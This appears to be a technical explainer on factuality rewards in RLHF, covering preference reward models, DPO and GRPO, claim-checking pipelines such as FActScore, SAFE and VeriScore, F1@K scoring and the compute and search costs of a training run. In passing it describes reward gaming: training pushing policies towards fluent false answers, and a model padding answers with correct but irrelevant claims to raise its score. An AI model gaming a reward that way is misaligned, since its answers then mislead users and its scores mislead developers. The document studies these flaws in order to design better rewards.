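# Reward models for factuality in reinforcement learning from human feedback: design and cost

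## Why a preference reward does not secure factual answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which one they would pick, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The technique became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and developers still use it as one stage of training after a model has learned to predict text. The language model being trained is called the policy. The system that scores its answers is called the reward model, whether it is a trained network, a prompted language model or a pipeline of several models.

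In ordinary RLHF, the reward score measures human approval. A person can approve of a false answer, particularly if it is well written and they don't know the subject, and training then makes such answers more common. A factuality reward replaces or supplements the approval score with one that depends on whether the answer is true.

### How a choice becomes a reward

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a model to answer users' questions instead of merely continuing their text. They then collect human preferences between answers and train the reward model on them. Finally, the policy writes new answers, called rollouts. The reward model scores each one, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

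The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built from OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors. The first step used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, and the second used rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. A contractor ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The third step used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so everything the policy learned about human preferences in that step came through the reward model.

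The usual way to fit a reward model to pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into the probability that a person picks the first answer over the second:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises, over all the pairs that people judged,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

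The loss for a pair is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one. When it scores the chosen answer 1 point below, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. The formula does not include the rater's reason for the choice. If a rater picks an answer without noticing that it contains an invented date, training favors that answer just as it would if the date were correct.

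The last step maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from which it started. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) averages log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, so it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely have written. The coefficient β sets the weight of this term. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. They also give the exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that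 they add up to one. When β is small, even a slight difference in reward between two answers greatly changes their relative probabilities.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is one of the algorithms for this maximisation. The older standard, PPO, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward, and an answer counts as good only when it beats that estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, dropped that network. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them all, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the first two get an advantage of +1 and the other two −1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all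 four answers score the same, the rewards give no basis for preferring any of them. GRPO also puts the KL penalty directly into the loss, where PPO usually subtracts it from the reward. GRPO needs a score for every answer, and *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question, so slow scoring delays the whole run.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without fresh rollouts and without a reward model running during training. Rafailov and colleagues take the exact solution above and solve it for the reward, which comes out as β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

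loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

and ordinary supervised training on a fixed file of better and worse answers can minimise it. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most force on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. Nothing in the algebra requires a human to have ranked the pair. A fact-checking program can do it, which is how DPO comes to be used for factuality.

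### Where approval and truth come apart

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of two answers to a question contains a false statement but is fuller and smoother than the accurate one. One rater in five spots the error. Those raters pick the false answer 10% of the time, and the others pick it 70% of the time. The false answer then wins 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 58% of comparisons, and a reward model that fits those choices perfectly scores it higher by log(0.58 / 0.42), about 0.32. If β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the false answer by e^3.2, roughly 25, and gives it 96% of the time.

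Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so the 96% is a limit rather than a forecast. But training can still turn a mild majority preference among raters into near-certainty in the model. Hiring more raters of the same kind would not help, because the reward model in the example has already learned their choices exactly. Only better error detection would help, and in this example the majority preference turns against the false answer once more than a third of raters catch the error.

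The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high. This figure doesn't measure how often they caught factual errors, since two people can miss the same mistake. When criteria conflicted, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first while labeling the training data. In the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which the paper explains with "since this is what we really care about". The reward model was therefore trained on labels that reflected different priorities from those used to judge the result.

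The other half of the problem is that raters who cannot check an answer's facts judge it on other qualities. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style, and lists length bias, a drift towards longer answers, among its known difficulties. Some of the clearest numbers come from LLM judges, language models that developers prompt to rate whole answers in place of people. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) shows one case in which correcting a factual error in an answer raised a judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. When such a judge was the sole reward for the model Qwen3-8B, the share of wrong claims in the model's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. I would not assume that the effect is the same size with human raters.

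Preference training does not necessarily make a model less truthful. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the input, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That version of GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, so the difference combines the effects of the written demonstrations and the preference reward. These are also tasks in which a rater can check the answer against the source text.

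### Early attempts to give raters evidence

Before ChatGPT, two projects tried to help raters judge factual accuracy by making the model show its sources. In one of them, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), GPT-3 used a text-only web browser to search, follow links and save quotations, then wrote an answer from those quotations. Raters compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, with the references beside them. The researchers reasoned that judging whether sources support a statement is much easier, and leaves less room for disagreement, than judging whether the statement is true.

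The best version of WebGPT won 56% of comparisons against answers that people had written using the same browser. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. But Nakano and colleagues did not directly test how often it invented things in long answers, because they found that labelers had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations. They also noted that the training procedure gives the model an incentive to pick sources that raters will find convincing, even if those sources don't reflect the evidence fairly. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, WebGPT said that wishes can come true by the power of thought, and quoted a web page as support. Citations also made its answers look more authoritative, which perhaps made the remaining errors easier to believe.

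*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, a system built on a 280-billion-parameter model. GopherCite narrowed the task further by requiring a word-for-word quotation with each answer, and a constraint on its output ensured that the quotation appeared in the source. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Answers passed both tests 80% of the time on a selection of factual questions and 67% of the time on questions asking for an explanation. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that a claim can be supported and still be false. The system used whatever documents the search engine returned, without weighing their reliability.

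Both systems are now obsolete, but the change they made has lasted. They replaced the task of judging whether a claim is true with that of judging whether a given text supports it, which a machine can also attempt.

### Short answers and long answers

How hard it is to check an answer depends on its length. If a question has a short, known answer, such as a year, a name or one option out of four, the reply only has to be compared with it. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* scores the multiple-choice science test GPQA by exact match. For PopQA, a set of short questions about less well-known things, it uses a language model to sort each reply into correct, incorrect or abstaining. The hallucination rate for short answers is the share of questions that the model being tested answers incorrectly.

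Long answers have no such key. In the same evaluation, Qwen3-8B's biographies contained 30 checkable claims on average, of which 8.8 were correct. Grading a whole text as right or wrong is not very informative when nearly every text contains some error. Even a model that gets each claim right with 98% probability, independently of the others, would write an error-free 50-claim answer only 36% of the time. The usual measure is therefore factual precision, the share of claims that are supported, and the hallucination rate for long answers is the share of claims that are unsupported.

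In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) explain why this measure is hard to obtain. A program can check a mathematical solution by symbolic computation or run code to see whether it gives the desired output, but no comparable procedure exists for four paragraphs on the history of a treaty. Comparison with a reference text fails because many different texts would be correct. An LLM judge working from memory may make the same factual errors as the policy. Chen and colleagues do without human checking because of its cost, which earlier work estimated at $4 per response.

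The remaining option is a pipeline that splits the answer into claims, searches for evidence on each and uses a language model to check whether the evidence supports the claim. Any of these steps can go wrong, so the result is an estimate. One such pipeline, VeriScore, took about two minutes per response in its original form.

Precision also counts errors only in what an answer includes. A better checker can't fix this, because nobody has a list of everything the answer should have included. An answer with one correct sentence scores 100%, the same as an answer with fifty, and is far easier to write. Researchers therefore usually report a second number beside precision. Chen and colleagues use the detail level, which is the number of supported claims in the answer.

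### Errors against a document and errors about the world

The word "hallucination" covers two failures that need different checks. Intrinsic hallucination is a conflict with material the user supplied, such as a summary that gives a figure missing from the report or a reply that contradicts the contract pasted above it. Extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the model's training data do not support, such as a wrong birthplace in a biography written from memory. Nobody can search all the training data for each claim, so in practice a checker compares the statement with documents from the web or from a collection it treats as reliable.

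For the first kind, the checker already has all the evidence and only has to read it. A summary that faithfully repeats a mistake in its source passes, as it should, because the user asked for fidelity to the source. For the second kind, the checker must first find the evidence. If the search returns nothing useful, the checker cannot distinguish a false claim from a true but obscure one. If the search returns a bad page, the verdict is wrong for a reason unrelated to the policy's output. A good score on summaries is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of answers from memory. InstructGPT's fall from 41% to 21% belongs to the first kind.

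### Reasoning models on long answers

Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, with non-reasoning models that the paper treats as their counterparts. They used six sets of prompts that call for long factual answers, from biographies to questions users had asked chatbots. They counted claims with VeriScore and used GPT-4o as an LLM judge to compare the helpfulness of each reasoning model's answers with that of its counterpart's. The figures are averages over the six sets.

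| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate over counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

Both reasoning models were less precise on all six sets. R1 also gave fewer supported facts than V3, while QwQ gave more than Qwen 2.5. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for several paragraphs, QwQ's answers contained about 43 supported claims, against 34 for Qwen 2.5. But the precision figures imply that they also contained roughly 33 unsupported claims, against 12 for Qwen 2.5.

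The last column shows that the judge favoured the less accurate model in both pairs, and by a wider margin in the pair with the larger loss of precision. Two pairs are only an illustration, but a reward built on this judge's verdicts would have pushed training towards answers with more errors.

Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is that the reasoning models trained mostly on mathematics and code, where rewarding the right result does not encourage care about facts. The comparison cannot settle this hypothesis, since the models in a pair may differ in more than their reasoning training. The precision figures also come from an automatic checker without human validation. Other groups began working on factuality training for reasoning models at about the same time, including Li and Ng (2025), who used short questions with known answers.

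All four models date from 2024 and early 2025, several generations back, so their scores do not indicate the error rate of a current system. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, from October 2025, repeats the claim that recent reasoning models hallucinate more, but it relies on two other papers for this and has no paired comparison of its own. It does test a later reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, from 2025. The 61.9% rate of wrong claims reported above for that model is the average over two sets of long-answer prompts before any factuality training. Those prompts and that checker differ from the ones in the table, so the figure cannot show whether the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models has narrowed.

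## How a long answer is checked claim by claim

The precision figures for the reasoning models came from VeriScore, one of three pipelines that have become standard for grading long answers. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues split biographies into claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the method to other subjects with SAFE, which checks claims against Google search results instead. Later that year, *VeriScore*, by Song, Kim and Iyyer, changed the rules for what counts as a claim.

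A short invented answer shows how much those rules matter:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. Warsaw is the capital of Poland. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. Her courage inspires everyone who hears of her. She later taught at the University of Oxford.

The last sentence is false because Curie taught in Paris. The splits in the table come from applying each pipeline's rules by hand, and a real run might split the text a little differently.

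| Statement | FActScore (human labels) | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw in 1867 | 2 claims, supported | 2 claims, supported | 1 claim, supported |
| Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 1 claim, irrelevant | removed | 1 claim, supported |
| Physics prize in 1903 | 2 claims, supported | 2 claims, supported | 1 claim, supported |
| Chemistry prize in 1911 | 2 claims, supported | 2 claims, supported | 1 claim, supported |
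| Her courage inspires everyone | 1 claim, not supported | 1 claim, not supported | not extracted |
| Taught at Oxford | 1 claim, not supported | 1 claim, not supported | 1 claim, not supported |
| Factual precision | 6 of 9, or 67% | 6 of 8, or 75% | 4 of 5, or 80% |

The same text gets three different scores before any verifier has made a mistake.

### Splitting the text

Whole sentences are too large to grade. Min and colleagues found that the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Failing such a sentence ignores its supported information, while labelling it "partly supported" leaves raters to disagree about how much support is enough. Min and colleagues therefore used atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A language model splits each sentence into atomic facts,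 following worked examples in its prompt. When human experts revised InstructGPT's lists, they split claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

The worked examples encourage overlapping claims. One splits the statement that NASA selected Michael Collins in its third group of astronauts in 1963 into five nested claims. The shortest is that he became an astronaut, and only the longest includes the year. If the year were wrong, four of the five would still pass. The same example describes Collins as back-up pilot for the Gemini 7 mission, but one of the claims leaves out "back-up". A correct sentence can thus yield a false claim, which would count against the policy.

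SAFE reuses this prompt with little change. Song and colleagues found that it turned a description of a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". They instead use verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is one such claim, and if the year is wrong, the whole claim fails.

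Some statements cannot be split into smaller claims without losing part of their meaning. One example is the claim that a championship victory solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that the victory strengthened the reputation. Such claims are more common outside biographies. In a sample of 200 claims from each source, claims from explanatory answers averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's biography claims.

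### Making each claim stand alone

A claim such as "She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903" is a poor search query because it doesn't name the person. FActScore can leave the pronoun in place because it checks every claim against the Wikipedia article on the person named in the prompt. SAFE searches the web instead, so it makes an extra model call for each claim to replace vague references with names.

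VeriScore extracts claims that need no further context. Its extraction model receives the user's question and one marked sentence, with up to three sentences before it and one after. This doesn't always work. Three annotators could not agree at all on the claim that Jessica Barboza was born in São Paulo, probably because several people have that name.

### Opinions and filler

FActScore and SAFE extract every claim, including opinions. In the human-labelled version of FActScore, raters mark each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A claim can be irrelevant because it has nothing to do with the person or because it elaborates on an earlier unsupported claim. For example, one biography said its subject had appeared on a television programme, but Wikipedia did not confirm the appearance, so raters marked the claim that the programme was a TV show as irrelevant. Irrelevant claims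 stay in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as false ones. In the automatic version, the verifier can only label claims "true" or "false", so it does not distinguish irrelevant claims from unsupported ones.

SAFE instead uses a language model to classify each claim as worth checking or not, and removes those that are not. When Song and colleagues tried this on five texts, it removed 11% of the 211 claims. They judged 58% of the removed claims to be relevant, including the construction date of a Sicilian castle in an answer to a question about beautiful castles. The 58% is only a rough guide because it is based on about two dozen removals, assessed by the developers of a competing tool.

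VeriScore leaves out opinions, advice, fiction, personal experience and hypotheticals when it extracts claims. In GPT-4's writing, it found 0.03 claims per sentence in short stories and 2.08 in biographies. But it doesn't check relevance, so a filler claim counts in full if the search results support it, as the Warsaw sentence does in the table. Chen and colleagues saw this problem in training, when a model that was asked about a man called Leon Wildes gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

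### Finding evidence and reaching a verdict

For each claim, FActScore's automatic version takes five passages from the subject's Wikipedia article. It places them before the claim, adds "True or False?" and compares the probabilities that a language model gives to the two answers. One variant adds a second test, which hides each word of the claim in turn and measures how well a retrieval-based model can fill the gap. A claim must pass both tests. The second test helps when the language model's assumptions override the evidence. For example, it rejected the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, which one language model had accepted, apparently because of his name. Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect.

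According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), SAFE runs five Google queries for every claim, and many of them return the same results. VeriScore runs one query, the claim itself. It keeps up to ten results but uses only their titles, links and short extracts. Human raters found the top result informative for 35.6% of claims and the tenth for 13.3%.

Song and colleagues define three verdicts based on the parts of a claim, such as who did something, when and where. A claim is supported if the results support every part and contradict none. It is contradicted if the results contradict some part and nothing supports that part. It is inconclusive if the results do not settle some part or conflict over it. VeriScore then counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported".

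### From verdicts to a score

Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the evidence supports. Then

precision: P = S / T

recall at K: R_K = min(S / K, 1)

F1 at K: F1@K = 2 · P · R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S = 0

F1@K, which Song and colleagues adopted from SAFE, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A model's VeriScore is the average F1@K of its answers, and an answer with no supported claims counts as zero. FActScore reports average precision and leaves out answers in which the model declined to respond, so declining doesn't lower the score.

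K is the number of supported claims at which an answer gets the full score for completeness. It stands in for the number of facts a complete answer would contain, which is unknown. Song and colleagues set K for each kind of prompt to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested. *FactAlign* (2024), a training method that uses SAFE's scores, fixes it at 100.

An answer with 20 supported claims out of 25 has a precision of 20 / 25 = 0.80 for any value of K, but the other two scores depend heavily on K.

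| K | Where the value comes from | Recall at K | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | VeriScore, users' requests to ChatGPT | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 26 | VeriScore, biographies | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 32 | VeriScore, LongFact questions | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 100 | *FactAlign* | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The choice of K also varies. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims rather than of all claims, which lowers K and raises scores. Adding a more verbose model to the comparison raises the median and lowers the other models' recall. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that changing the pool of models could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) use a different formula for recall. They divide the number of all claims by K, not only the supported ones, so false claims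 count towards recall. With K at 26, this raises the example's F1 from 0.78 to 0.87.

If F1@K is used as a reward, K also determines how much the reward encourages guessing. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (T + K), so adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is above S / (T + K), which is half the current score. For the example answer, this threshold is 16% with K at 100 and 39% with K at 26. If K is 20 or less, recall is already full and the threshold is about 80%.

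Rewarding longer answers can change how models rank. On short factual questions, where K was only 4, 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims were supported, compared with 72.7% of Claude 3 Haiku's. Haiku still got the higher VeriScore because it wrote 5.5 claims per answer, while GPT-4o wrote 3.4.

K also can't be used to identify which facts are missing. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Because the formulas give every claim equal weight, adding any other supported claim would improve the biography's recall as much as adding the missing one.

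### Support or absence of contradiction

A builder has to decide whether a claim passes only when search results support it or whenever they don't contradict it. Suppose that search results support 20 claims in the 25-claim answer, contradict one and contain nothing on the other four. Under the first rule, 20 claims pass and precision is 80%, while under the second, 24 pass and the score is 96%.

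The gap was even wider in the 320 claims that annotators labeled for Song and colleagues using search results. The annotators found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. A test that rejected only contradicted claims would have passed 97% of them, so a reward based on it would barely distinguish one answer from another. Web pages rarely contradict a made-up detail, because nobody has had a reason to write about it.

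But a lack of support is weak evidence that a claim is false. Song and colleagues followed up 15 of the inconclusive claims by reading the full pages and searching further. Two were too vague to check, a full page confirmed one, and a popular science article weakly contradicted another. The other 11 remained inconclusive. They also examined a separate batch of claims that VeriScore had rejected. One was that Japanese people had encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which might well be true, but no search extract mentions both parts of the claim together.

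All three pipelines still count a true claim as a failure if they find no evidence for it. In training, that would steer the policy towards well-documented facts and discourage accurate but obscure ones. Leaving claims without evidence out of the count would avoid this and give the example 20 out of 21, or 95%. But the policy could then make such claims without penalty, and training it to raise its score could teach it to write more of them. The absence-of-contradiction test has the same weakness in a stronger form because it rewards these claims.

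The verifier can also report missing evidence as a separate category, so that the reward function determines how to score it. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train a fact-checking model that labels claims as supported, refuted, conflicting or insufficiently documented, and they specify that insufficient evidence does not mean a claim is false. A reward could then penalise refuted claims more heavily than insufficiently documented ones, although the heavier penalty would seldom apply because search results rarely contradict a claim outright.

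For summaries, where the user wants fidelity to the source, support is the natural test.

### A fixed corpus or the live web

With a fixed corpus, the evidence for a claim stays the same, so a builder can reproduce a reward. Min and colleagues chose Wikipedia because it covers people widely and seldom contradicts itself. They define precision relative to a source that users trust and do not claim to measure truth in general. The procedure can use other collections. In a trial with ten questions about papers on language processing, they replaced Wikipedia with an archive of such papers. The automatic score was 73.6%, compared with 66.2% from human checking.

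The drawback of checking claims against Wikipedia is its limited coverage. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and confirmed three. One concerned a memoir by Hibo Wardere that was mentioned on Google Books but not on Wikipedia. Thirty claims are too few to show how common such gaps are, and the problem should be worse for subjects that Wikipedia covers less well than people.

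*FactAlign* replaced SAFE's Google searches with retrieval from Wikipedia to save money. Its counts of supported claims per answer correlated at 0.93 with those from the original SAFE, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. High correlations show that answers keep roughly the same order, but the scores themselves may still shift. Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of evidence source affected scores more than the choice of training method.

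The live web covers more subjects and more recent events, but its contents and search rankings change, so the same answer can earn a different reward a month later. A search may also return a page that contains a verdict on the claim. To prevent this in their tests, Wang and colleagues block professional fact-checking sites and discard pages that are undated or newer than the claim. The date rule suits a benchmark of old claims better than a policy that has to answer questions about current events.

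### How closely the checkers match people

Min and colleagues had InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based chatbot PerplexityAI each write biographies of 183 people, and freelance fact-checkers labelled the claims using Wikipedia. A typical biography contained 26 to 41 claims, for a total of well over 15,000. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. Some of their disagreements had no clear answer. For instance, Wikipedia calls Gerhard Fischer an inventor but also explains that someone else had invented the metal detector decades before he patented his.

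According to the paper's abstract, the automatic version has an error rate below 2%. That figure is the difference between the average human score and the average automatic score for a model, using whichever variant came closest. The table compares two of the variants, and its last two rows give their F1 scores for identifying individual unsupported claims. This is the standard F1 measure for classifiers and is unrelated to K.

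| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, human labels | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Precision, Llama 7B verifier with the word-hiding test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| Precision, ChatGPT verifier | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| F1 on unsupported claims, Llama verifier | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| F1 on unsupported claims, ChatGPT verifier | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

The Llama verifier misjudged many individual claims, but its errors in the two directions largely cancelled out, so its average score for ChatGPT's biographies was within half a point of the human average. The ChatGPT verifier judged single claims more accurately but accepted too many false ones. An accurate average may be enough for comparing models over hundreds of answers, but a reward has to score one answer at a time, and errors have much less room to cancel across some 30 claims. The per-claim figures are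 therefore more useful for choosing a verifier for training.

These labels measure agreement with Wikipedia. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* compared FActScore with three annotators who could use the whole internet, on 786 claims from biographies. FActScore matched the annotators' majority verdict on only 70.0% of claims, and the paper attributes the low agreement mainly to Wikipedia's limited coverage. SAFE matched it on 84.5%, and the paper's own method on 89.3%. The comparison is a useful independent check on SAFE, which, according to Song and colleagues, its developers had evaluated only on FActScore's biography data. But it also covers only biographies, and SAFE is meant for many other subjects.

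Song and colleagues tested extraction and verification separately. For extraction, three raters compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on 120 texts from eight sources. They preferred SAFE's in 26 of the 360 judgements, 19 of them only slightly. The comparison somewhat favoured VeriScore, because the raters were told to choose the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content, and SAFE ran without the relevance check that is supposed to remove some unverifiable content.

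For verification, they used the 320 labelled claims mentioned above. Three annotators labelled the same 50 claims and all agreed on 82% of them. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.73. Only one person labelled each of the other 270 claims.

GPT-4o had an overall F1 of 0.841 against these labels when it chose among three verdicts and the researchers then merged them into two. It scored 0.813 when asked for two verdicts directly, although the other three models tested did better with two. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.841 on supported claims but only 0.731 on unsupported ones, and Amatya and colleagues' human audit also found VeriScore's rejections less reliable than its acceptances. The paper's text attributes the 0.841 to Llama 3 8B, a smaller model that Song and colleagues trained to replace GPT-4o, but its results table lists that figure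 for GPT-4o itself, so anyone planning to use the smaller model as a reward should measure its accuracy again.

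## What it costs to score one training run

To budget for online training, a builder has to multiply the cost of checking one answer by the number of answers in the whole run. For a claim-by-claim pipeline, the scoring bill is

cost = N · G · (e · p_e + s · p_s + v · p_v)

N is the number of prompts, G is the number of rollouts per prompt, and e, s and v are the numbers of extraction calls, searches and verification calls that one response needs. Each p is the price of one such call or search. Some methods described later merge these calls, and others need no search.

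### Sixty calls for one answer

Rajendhran and colleagues counted the calls VeriScore makes for an average response of 14 sentences and 23 claims. Each sentence needs an extraction call, and each claim needs a search and a verification call, for a total of 14 + 23 + 23 = 60 calls. The whole check takes about 100 seconds. Across the 200 responses they timed, extraction and verification took an average of 83.0 seconds and the searches 21.4, so eliminating search time would have saved only about a fifth of the total.

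The number of searches varies with the text and even more with the pipeline. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured 19.18 searches per response for VeriScore and 106.90 for SAFE on the same two test sets. SAFE can need 13 calls for a single claim: five searches, five model calls to write the search queries, and three more model calls to prepare and judge the claim.

The design of the reward also affects the cost of scoring, because longer lists of claims require more searches and verification calls. Chen and colleagues trained one version of their model with a large bonus for supported claims, and its answers contained 61 claims on average, compared with 40 for their main version. Scoring the version with the large bonus therefore takes about 50% more searches.

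The formula covers only the factuality part of a reward. The main version of Chen and colleagues' reward also uses an LLM judge, which writes its own answer to the prompt and then compares the policy's answer with it. This adds one fairly long model call per response.

### The count for a whole run

This example uses the size of Chen and colleagues' online run, which made one pass through about 3,920 prompts with four rollouts for each. The totals in the table are calculated from those figures and the 60-call count, not measured during the run.

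| | Per response | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1 | 15,680 |
| Extraction calls | 14 | 219,520 |
| Searches | 23 | 360,640 |
| Verification calls | 23 | 360,640 |
| All calls | 60 | 940,800 |
| Time, one response after another | 100 seconds | 18 days |
| Time, one response after another | 5 seconds | 22 hours |

The 5-second figure comes from Chen and colleagues' rebuilt version of VeriScore, which averages slightly less than that. The original works through a response largely in sequence. The new version sends the extraction requests for all sentences together, starts each search without waiting for the previous one, and then sends all the verification requests together. It makes the same kinds of calls, so the speedup does not reduce the search bill.

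The true number of calls was probably higher. The trained model's answers on the test sets contained 40 claims. If the answers in training did too, and had proportionally more sentences, each would have needed about 104 calls, for a total of 1.6 million. The number of rollouts matters even more. With 64 rollouts per prompt, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the same prompts would need 15 million calls at 60 calls per response.

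### Latency and throughput

The 18 days and the 22 hours both assume that the pipeline finishes one response before starting the next. A real system works on many at once. Its latency is the time between sending a response and receiving its score, while its throughput is the number of scores it returns per second:

throughput = responses in progress / latency

Suppose each training step uses 32 prompts with four rollouts per prompt, for a total of 128 responses. A run of 3,920 prompts then takes about 123 steps. If all 128 scores come back after 5 seconds, scoring adds only about 10 minutes to the run. Even a latency of 100 seconds would add only about 3.4 hours, provided the system could score 128 responses at the same time.

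In practice, limits on search can determine how long scoring takes. The 128 responses in one step need 2,944 searches. Chen and colleagues bought theirs from Serper, a service that returns Google results. Toolradar, a software directory, lists limits of 100 queries per second for Serper's 500,000-query package and 300 for its largest. At 100 per second, the searches take 29 seconds for one step and an hour for the whole run, however fast the verifier is. A daily cap can slow the run much more. According to Searlo's *SERP API pricing, 2026* (2026), Google's own search interface allows 10,000 queries a day, which would stretch the run to 36 days. Google has closed that interface to new customers and will shut it down on 1 January 2027.

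The verifier's GPUs can also process only so many requests at once. The rest wait in a queue, which raises latency. A builder should therefore time the pipeline on a full training batch, because the time for a single test response may be several times too low.

### Where the money goes

Chen and colleagues used 72 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs for the online stage:

| Use | GPUs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claim extraction and verification | 32 | 44% |
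| Training the policy | 32 | 44% |
| Inference | 8 | 11% |

Checking facts took as many GPUs as training did, partly because the policy was small. The policy was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, while the verifier was a Llama model with 70 billion, running in eight copies on four GPUs each. With a larger policy and the same verifier, the verifier's share of the GPUs would be smaller.

GPU rents have risen over the past year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 from an index of actual transactions and a median advertised rate of $3.53 across 36 listings. These figures cover different kinds of contract, so they don't form a single price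 series. But Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* also reported that H100 rents had risen 35% since January 2026.

Toolradar lists Serper's package of 500,000 searches at $375, or $0.75 per 1,000, the rate Rajendhran and colleagues also used in 2025. The largest package lowers the rate to $0.30 but costs $3,750 up front, and the credits expire after six months. Searlo, which sells a competing product, lists much higher prices for two other search services, $5 per 1,000 for Google's interface and $8 for Tavily. Searches for the example run would cost about $1,800 with Google or $2,900 with Tavily, compared with $270 at Serper's $0.75 rate.

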